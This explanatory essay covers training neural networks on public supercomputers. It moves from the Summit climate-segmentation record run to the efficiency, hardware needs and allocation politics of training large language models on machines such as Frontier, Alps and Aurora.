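Some delay remained because a GPU can exchange one layer's gradient while it computes the next, but has nothing left to compute while it exchanges the last one. The team therefore used gradients one step late. In its simplest form, ordinary training updates the parameters w at step k by the rule w(k+1) = w(k) − η·g(k), where g is the averaged gradient and η sets the size of the update. The lagged version is w(k+1) = w(k) − η·g(k−1), so the GPUs can start the next step while the latest gradients are still crossing the network. Each update is then slightly out of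 date, but in a test of DeepLabv3+ on 1,536 GPUs this made almost no difference to the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

### Making rare pixels count

About 98.2 percent of the pixels were background, 1.7 percent belonged to atmospheric rivers and less than 0.1 percent to cyclones. A network that labels every pixel as background is therefore 98.2 percent accurate, and the team's network did learn to do this.

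The remedy was a weighted loss, in which errors on rare classes count for more. The team first weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, so that all three would contribute about equally, but the weights then differed so much between pixels that training became numerically unstable, especially in FP16. The inverse square root of the frequency worked better. With these weights, the penalty for missing a cyclone pixel was about 37 times the penalty for marking one falsely. With the original weights, the ratio would have been 37 squared, or nearly 1,400. Even the milder weighting made the network more likely to mark too many pixels, and in one of the paper's examples it drew a cyclone too large.

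Summit's speed also helped accuracy more directly. In early experiments on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer, the team had used only the four variables it thought most important. Summit was fast enough for the team to use all 16, which improved the results dramatically.

### How fast it ran

The largest run used 4,560 of Summit's 4,608 nodes, or 27,360 GPUs. In FP16, DeepLabv3+ trained at a sustained 999 petaflop/s, with a peak of 1.13 exaflop/s. Parallel efficiency was 90.7 percent, where 100 percent would mean speed grew in proportion to the number of GPUs.

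Each V100 GPU can do at most 125 teraflop/s on its Tensor Cores, so 27,360 GPUs have a combined limit of 3.42 exaflop/s. The sustained speed was about 29 percent of that. Most of the gap arose within each GPU rather than from communication between GPUs, since a single GPU training the same network alone reached only 31 percent of its limit. The Tensor Cores did the matrix arithmetic so quickly that other work took up much of the time. Copying and rearranging data in memory took 26 percent of each FP16 step, compared with 9 percent in FP32. As a result, FP16 training was only about three times as fast as FP32 training, which ran at 326 petaflop/s, although the hardware limit for FP16 is eight times as high.

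### How well it learned

The 999 petaflop/s figure measures how fast Summit processed images, not whether training on 27,360 GPUs produces a good network. The team trained to convergence, the point where further training brings little improvement, on at most 1,024 nodes (6,144 GPUs), in runs of about two hours. The published curves for DeepLabv3+, the network that set the record, stop at 1,536 GPUs; only those for Tiramisu reach 6,144.

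Adding GPUs in data parallelism usually means using more images for each update. In their single-GPU tests, Kurth and colleagues processed two images at a time in FP16. At two images per GPU, the full machine would use 54,720 images per update, more than the roughly 50,000 in the training set. Summit could process the entire set in less than a second, but it would update the network only about once. Larger batches can reduce the number of updates needed to train a network, but only up to a point, and they can make it less accurate. To keep training stable, the team limited how far each layer could change relative to the size of its existing parameters. They still expected pure data parallelism to become numerically difficult on larger machines, and they considered splitting the model across processors indispensable.

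The accuracy results support that concern. The team measured intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the network and the labels assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. DeepLabv3+ reached 73 percent and Tiramisu 59 percent. The slides also give about 73 percent as the best result, but only about 55 percent for batches of more than 1,500 images, a small fraction of the batch size the full machine would have used. Better training settings might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, since the team had done little tuning at large scale.

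Even the 73 percent is hard to interpret, because it measures agreement with the rule-based labels. In some places the network's boundaries looked better than the labels, but these differences still count as errors. Labels drawn by experts would make a better test. *Deploying Scientific AI Networks at Petaflop Scale on Secure Large Scale HPC* (2020) reports that Berkeley Lab's ClimateNet project uses them.

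The network became DeepCAM, the storm-finding task in the MLPerf HPC benchmark. *MLPerf HPC* (2021) lists several changes to it, including a new encoder (the part that extracts features from the image) and an optimizer better suited to large batches. The benchmark sets a quality target, so a fast run that learns poorly no longer counts as a success.

### The Cori run and the other winner

A year earlier, several members of the team had trained networks on about 9,600 nodes of Berkeley's Cori supercomputer, which used Intel Xeon Phi processors instead of GPUs (Kurth, Zhang and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Learning at 15PF*). Their climate network drew boxes around storms, which is less precise than outlining them, and learned partly by trying to reconstruct unlabelled images. It sustained about 13 petaflop/s on a 15-terabyte dataset. The Summit run was about 75 times as fast, and the move from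 FP32 to FP16 accounts for roughly a factor of three.

The Cori team dealt with slow nodes differently. It divided the machine into groups whose nodes synchronized with each other, but each group sent its updates to central servers without waiting for the other groups. A slow node then delayed only its own group. However, gradients computed from outdated parameters can make training take more steps. On Cori, other groups could update the parameters several times while one group was computing its gradients, whereas the delay on Summit was always exactly one step.

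The Oak Ridge project that shared the 2018 prize used a program called CoMet rather than training a neural network. CoMet compares genetic variants across a population to find those that tend to occur together, which can help researchers trace the genetics of conditions such as opioid addiction. Joubert, Weighill and colleagues (2018), in *Attacking the opioid epidemic*, reported nearly 300 quadrillion comparisons per second. The program peaked at 2.36 exaflop/s in mixed precision, on 99 percent of Summit according to insideHPC's *Supercomputing Takes on the Opioid Crisis* (2019).

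CoMet was twice as fast as the climate program because Wayne Joubert, an Oak Ridge computational scientist, had rearranged its mathematics to suit the Tensor Cores. OLCF's *ORNL team recognized as Gordon Bell Finalist for breakthrough genomic data science* (2018) reported a gain of more than 20,000-fold over the previous best program. CoMet is arguably as good an example of Objective 2 as the climate network, because it ran a large data analysis on a simulation machine using circuits that Nvidia had built for AI.

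### AI in the rest of Summit's work

Prize entries are unusual by design, so they are poor evidence of how most scientists used the machine. In *Learning to Scale the Summit*, Joubert, Messer and colleagues surveyed 662 project-years from Summit's opening to about the middle of its life, counting a project once for each year it ran. About a third actively used AI, and another 8 percent had an indirect connection to it, such as plans to use it. In INCITE, the programme that awards about 60 percent of Oak Ridge's computing time, the share of projects actively using AI rose from 20 percent in 2019 to about 31 percent.

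These figures count projects and don't measure how much of Summit's time went to AI. A simulation that includes one small neural network counts the same as a training run on the whole machine. More than half of the project-years came from the laboratory's discretionary programme, which had only a fifth of the computing time. The survey relied mainly on proposals, and those for discretionary projects were about a page long.

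In the larger programmes, the most common use of AI was to replace one part of a simulation, such as its treatment of turbulence, with a trained network. Training a single network across the whole machine, as the climate team did, was much rarer. Joubert and colleagues list another such project, which reconstructed the electron density of materials from microscope images. It ran on 4,600 nodes and peaked at 2.15 exaflop/s, nearly twice the climate network's peak.

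### From finding storms to forecasting them

Newer climate and weather networks do more than label simulation output. *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with up to 10 billion parameters that adds local detail to coarse climate data. Its training ran at up to 1.8 exaflop/s on 32,768 GPUs. Other networks forecast the weather. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on four decades of reconstructed global weather, using Argonne's Aurora supercomputer. The 40-billion-parameter version sustained 10.21 exaflop/s on 10,080 nodes, which is about ten times the Summit record and 38 percent of the hardware's limit.

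AERIS also splits its model across nodes, as the Summit team had called for. One copy of the 40-billion-parameter model occupies 720 nodes, which divide its layers and each weather map among them. The full run therefore needed only 14 copies and 1,960 images per update, even though Aurora is much larger than Summit.

In tests on weather from 2020, AERIS made better forecasts than the European weather centre's IFS ensemble, a leading physics-based system, and remained stable for up to 90 days. But its record speed, like Summit's, was measured in a performance test. The Argonne team projected that fully training the 40-billion-parameter model would take about 15 hours at that speed.

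AI models that forecast weather well cannot yet predict how storms will change in a warmer climate, which is the question that motivated the Summit project. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin Schmidt, 2026) describes a comparison of AI models of the atmosphere. The models did well at short-term forecasts, but they gave widely different and mostly unreliable answers when researchers raised ocean temperatures everywhere. Schmidt, a climate scientist, explains that the models learn correlations from past weather and rely on those correlations persisting. They also don't respond to carbon dioxide, so climate scientists still need physical simulations to produce the future storms that a network like the one on Summit could then find.

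Climate models that combine physics with trained components are mostly still experimental, partly because it is hard to connect old Fortran programs to AI components written in Python. The 2016 strategic plan had made this kind of software problem central to Objective 2. AI may help remove the difficulty. Schmidt cites an August 2026 paper in which AI agents quickly translated a complete ocean model into JAX, a Python-based system that runs on GPUs, without compromising the physics.

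The 2026 Gordon Bell Prize went to a Chinese team for a quantum chemistry simulation of the iron-molybdenum cluster that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. The simulation uses a neural network to represent the quantum state of the cluster's electrons, according to Yicai's *问鼎戈登·贝尔奖 曙光8000实现超算应用新突破* (2026). Zhao reported in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (2026) that it sustained 5.6 exaflop/s in mixed precision and 1.5 in FP64 on one of China's exascale machines.

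## Whether scientific supercomputers suit the training of frontier AI models

The climate networks on Summit had fewer than 50 million parameters, while large language models have billions, and some have more than a trillion. To train a model that size, a laboratory needs hardware that trains efficiently, enough of it to finish in a reasonable time, and permission for one project to use it for months. Public machines train efficiently, but their size is a much greater limitation, and many other scientists are waiting to use them.

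### How efficiently the hardware trains large models

In 2023 Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tested the training of language models with 22 billion, 175 billion and one trillion parameters on the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer (*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*).

Memory was the first obstacle. By the team's count, each parameter takes up at least 14 bytes during training: six for the parameter itself, which the program keeps in both FP32 and FP16, four for its gradient, and four for a running average that guides the updates. A trillion parameters therefore need 14 terabytes, and a Frontier GPU has 64 gigabytes. Even without intermediate results, one copy of the model fills 219 GPUs. The team combined several ways of dividing it:

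- **Tensor parallelism** cuts the matrices in each layer into strips and gives each GPU one strip. The GPUs must combine their partial results after every layer, so the team kept this exchange inside a node, where the links are several times as fast as the network.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of GPUs a few consecutive layers. Training examples pass from group to group as on an assembly line.
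- **Sharded data parallelism** works like the data parallelism on Summit, but spreads some of the stored values across the copies of the model so that each GPU holds only a share. The team chose a light version that divides only the running averages.

Some stages of a pipeline are idle at the start and end of each update. With p stages and m small batches, the idle time is about (p − 1)/m of the working time. The trillion-parameter model had 64 stages of two layers each. With 64 examples per update, sent through one at a time, its GPUs would be idle for almost as long as they worked. The team used 1,600 examples, which reduces the idle time to about 4 percent of the working time. Each stage occupied eight GPUs, so one copy of the model took 512.

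The software also had to be adapted, because the training program, Megatron-DeepSpeed, combines code that Nvidia and Microsoft wrote for Nvidia GPUs, and Frontier uses AMD GPUs. A conversion tool translated the Nvidia-specific code. Some components that normally compile while the program runs failed to do so on AMD's platform, so the team compiled them in advance. AMD's developers helped provide substitutes for Nvidia's libraries. The team also adapted FlashAttention, a faster method for computing how the words in a text relate to one another, which raised speed by up to 30 percent.

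A Frontier GPU has a theoretical FP16 peak of 191.5 teraflop/s. The 22-billion-parameter model reached 38.38 percent of this peak, the 175-billion-parameter model 36.14 percent and the trillion-parameter model 31.96 percent. In 2024, Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model on Nvidia hardware. Going from 1,024 to 3,072 GPUs, the trillion-parameter model lost no efficiency when the batch size grew with the number of GPUs, and it kept 87 percent of its efficiency when the batch size stayed the same.

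The team didn't train any of these models to completion, and ran the largest for only ten iterations. Such short runs are enough to measure speed, but not to show whether training stays stable or how often faults interrupt it.

### Complete training runs on public machines

Better evidence comes from Apertus, an open language model that Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its 70-billion-parameter version trained for about three months on the Alps supercomputer and used more than 6 million GPU-hours, on up to 4,096 of the machine's 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process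 it and four to compute the gradient, so this speed equals about 304 teraflop/s per GPU, or 31 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak. Frontier reached almost the same share with the trillion-parameter model.

Getting there took months of repairs. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, shows early runs on 2,048 GPUs whose speed varied widely. Most of the causes lay outside the AI program:

- Other users' jobs slowed the shared file system, so the team moved its 63-terabyte dataset to solid-state storage.
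- A Linux bug that developers had patched in 2022 was still present in the newest version the centre had approved for Alps, and it crashed nodes.
- The operating system filled GPU memory with copies of files and failed to clear them.
- On a busy network, short control messages got stuck in traffic.

The storage trouble returned when the team moved to an 8-billion-parameter model, because a smaller model processes its data faster. Other faults hardly appear on small machines. In a later training stage, programs on the same node picked communication ports at random and sometimes picked the same one. The chance of such a collision was about 0.6 percent at small scale and 78 percent on 256 nodes. A storm also interrupted the centre's lake-water cooling.

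Coles and colleagues conclude that such training is feasible on a general-purpose academic machine but needs substantial and sustained engineering. The Swiss project has continued with *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which extends the models from text to other kinds of input.

An Intel team trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on Argonne's Aurora, using 4 trillion tokens for each. The larger model averaged 67.0 percent on nine standard tests, according to *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026), against 68.5 percent for a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI trained on somewhat more data. The team used 3,072 of Aurora's 127,488 GPU tiles (each GPU has two). They also tried a 220-billion-parameter model on up to 12,288 tiles and kept about 90 percent efficiency, but stopped training it at 100 billion tokens.

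One program for training AI models on a supercomputer started each run with spare nodes and swapped one in after a failure. It also watched for nodes that kept running but produced invalid numbers, which would otherwise have spread through the model and into its saved copies. This work is separate from AuroraGPT, Argonne's own project to build language models for science. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025) describes how the OpenGPT-X project in Germany trained the 7-billion-parameter model Teuken on the JUWELS Booster supercomputer.

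These runs resolve most doubts about efficiency, at least for models up to 70 billion parameters. All of them are much smaller than the largest runs by companies.

### How much hardware a frontier model needs

Dash and colleagues give the example of training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, which would take 6 × 10^12 × 20 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At 31.96 percent of peak, the 3,072 GPUs in their largest test deliver about 1.9 × 10^17 operations per second, so they would need about 20 years. Frontier has roughly 9,400 nodes with eight GPUs each, counting the two chips on every AMD card separately, as the team did. All 75,000 GPUs would take about ten months at the same efficiency.

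The GPUs probably wouldn't stay that efficient if training used the whole machine. It has room for about 147 copies of the model, and at 1,600 examples per copy, each update would use about 235,000 examples. The largest batch the Oak Ridge team knew of in an open language model was equivalent to about 8,000 examples, and the team warned that very large batches can make training diverge. With a batch of 8,000, each copy would get about 54 examples for its 64 pipeline stages, and the GPUs would spend more time idle than working. Training would take about 20 months instead of ten, although a more elaborate schedule could recover some of the lost time.

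However, the calculation assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Intel's 220-billion-parameter model used 10 billion parameters at a time. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion at a time would need one-twentieth of the operations, or about two weeks on all of Frontier at the same efficiency.

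According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By its count, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations in February 2025. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would occupy all of Frontier for more than three years. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would get a better result.

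The table compares whole machines, assuming that each runs at 32 percent of its 16-bit peak. An "H100 equivalent" is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 GPU. The figure for Meta's Prometheus site is an estimate by Epoch AI, and the others are calculated from GPU counts and rated speeds.

| Machine | H100 equivalents | Time for 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Alps (GH200 chips only) | 11,000 | 13 months |
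| Frontier | 15,000 | 10 months |
| Aurora | 30,000 | 5 months |
| Solstice, as announced | 230,000 | 3 weeks |
| Meta Prometheus, May 2026 | 760,000 | 6 days |

Solstice, the 100,000-GPU machine planned for Argonne, would have been the largest AI site in the world in the spring of 2025. But the size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so Solstice's rank depends heavily on when it opens. The Frontier supercomputer also draws far less power than the largest AI sites, at about 25 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment.

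Developers also use more than a single site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or more than 100 Frontiers. About half of its computing that year served users. Most of its research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A public laboratory developing a frontier model would need time for experiments too, so the ten-month figure understates how long the work would take.

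Public institutions' share of AI supercomputer performance fell from 60 percent in 2019 to 20 percent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI reports that public capacity still grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold.

### Who gets the machine, and for how long

The Energy Department awards time on its leadership supercomputers through separate programmes. INCITE distributes about 60 percent of the time through a yearly competition, in which reviewers judge each project's scientific merit and its readiness for a very large machine. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge favours research related to the department's missions. Laboratory directors award the rest at their discretion.

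Frontier limits even its largest jobs to 12 hours, according to Oak Ridge's user guide, so a ten-month training run would take about 600 consecutive jobs. Teams can work within such limits by chaining jobs together, as the Apertus team did on Alps. The scheduler signaled each job shortly before its time ran out, the job saved the state of the model, and the next job continued from there. The team also saved the model every 250 updates to limit how much work a crash could destroy.

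Priority is the harder problem, because each new job normally has to wait its turn. The Swiss centre gave Apertus special priority and moved nodes from its other platforms to meet release deadlines. When other urgent work took up most of Alps, the centre guaranteed the model a minimum rate of progress. Preparing the text also strained the shared storage so much that other users temporarily had less access to it.

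The Swiss could spare six million GPU-hours, which is about 6 percent of what Alps's GH200 chips can provide in a year. A model that needed all of Frontier for ten months would take about 83 percent of the machine's year, more than INCITE awards to all its projects combined. It would displace every one of those projects, along with part of the research in the other programmes. Reviewers could not approve that on scientific merit alone, so it would take a political decision that the model mattered more than a year of fusion, materials and climate research.

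### Should public laboratories try?

The main arguments for public training are openness and control. Coles and colleagues argue that science needs models whose data and methods others can inspect and reproduce, and that countries need models that comply with their own laws. Apertus comes with its training code and a full account of its data, which companies rarely provide even when they release a model's parameters. *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute (Davies and Vipra, 2025), adds that access to computing largely determines who can take part in AI development. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that the falling public share of AI supercomputing may limit academic researchers' access to frontier capabilities.

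Most of these arguments support public models without requiring them to be as large as companies' largest models. A 70-billion-parameter model can be reproducible and comply with European law. Only the concern about frontier capabilities requires frontier scale, because researchers can't train a smaller model to study an ability that appears only in larger ones.

*Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022), by Daniel Reed, Dennis Gannon and Jack Dongarra, argues that governments will have to design future machines together with cloud companies, because those companies have already built systems much larger than scientific supercomputers and their demand now shapes the chip market. The paper is about scientific computing in general, but the growth of company clusters since then has made its argument stronger for AI.

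The Energy Department's own plans mostly follow this approach. In August 2026 it launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for science, whose parameters anyone can download (Department of Energy, 2026). For the first, Genesis-Science-1, national laboratories will supply scientific material, design tests and check the results. The company Arcee AI will train the model and find the computing power, according to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*. The department is thus relying on a partner to provide computing for its flagship open model, even though it has some of the world's fastest supercomputers. This could be a sensible division of labour, since the laboratories' data and expertise may be scarcer than GPUs.

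The Department of Energy is also backing smaller scientific models. Its Transformational AI Models Consortium will build them using the laboratories' own data and facilities, according to *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. These models suit the existing machines far better than frontier models do. Full training of the AERIS weather model, for example, would take Aurora away from other projects for less than a day.

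Partnership makes public researchers less independent, because companies now pay for some of the computing they use and can decide not to renew it. Microsoft has promised $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). In October 2026, a group of companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Credits also tend to be worth less than cash, since researchers can spend them only on the donor's products.

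For now, the case for using scientific supercomputers is stronger for training scientific models and open language models of about Apertus's size than for training frontier models. Public laboratories have trained both without giving up most of their other work. A machine like Solstice could make frontier-scale training practical, but only if the department controls enough of its computing time.

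### What companies may do on the newest federal machines

Companies have long had access to the department's supercomputers. Under its usual rules, a company pays nothing for computing time if it publishes its results, and the full cost if it keeps them private. In both cases the government owns the machine and decides who uses it.

Some of the newest machines, however, come from public-private partnerships. When the department announced its agreement with AMD for Lux and Discovery in October 2025, an official told Reuters that the companies would provide the machines and capital, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. Argonne's agreement with Nvidia and Oracle is another such partnership. The Genesis order directed the department to draw up standard partnership agreements, with rules for owning and licensing the resulting inventions and protecting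 trade secrets.

The launch announcements did not give each side's share of the computing time, which matters more than the number of GPUs. With half of Solstice, the department could train the example trillion-parameter model in about six weeks if it kept its other projects off that half until the run finished.
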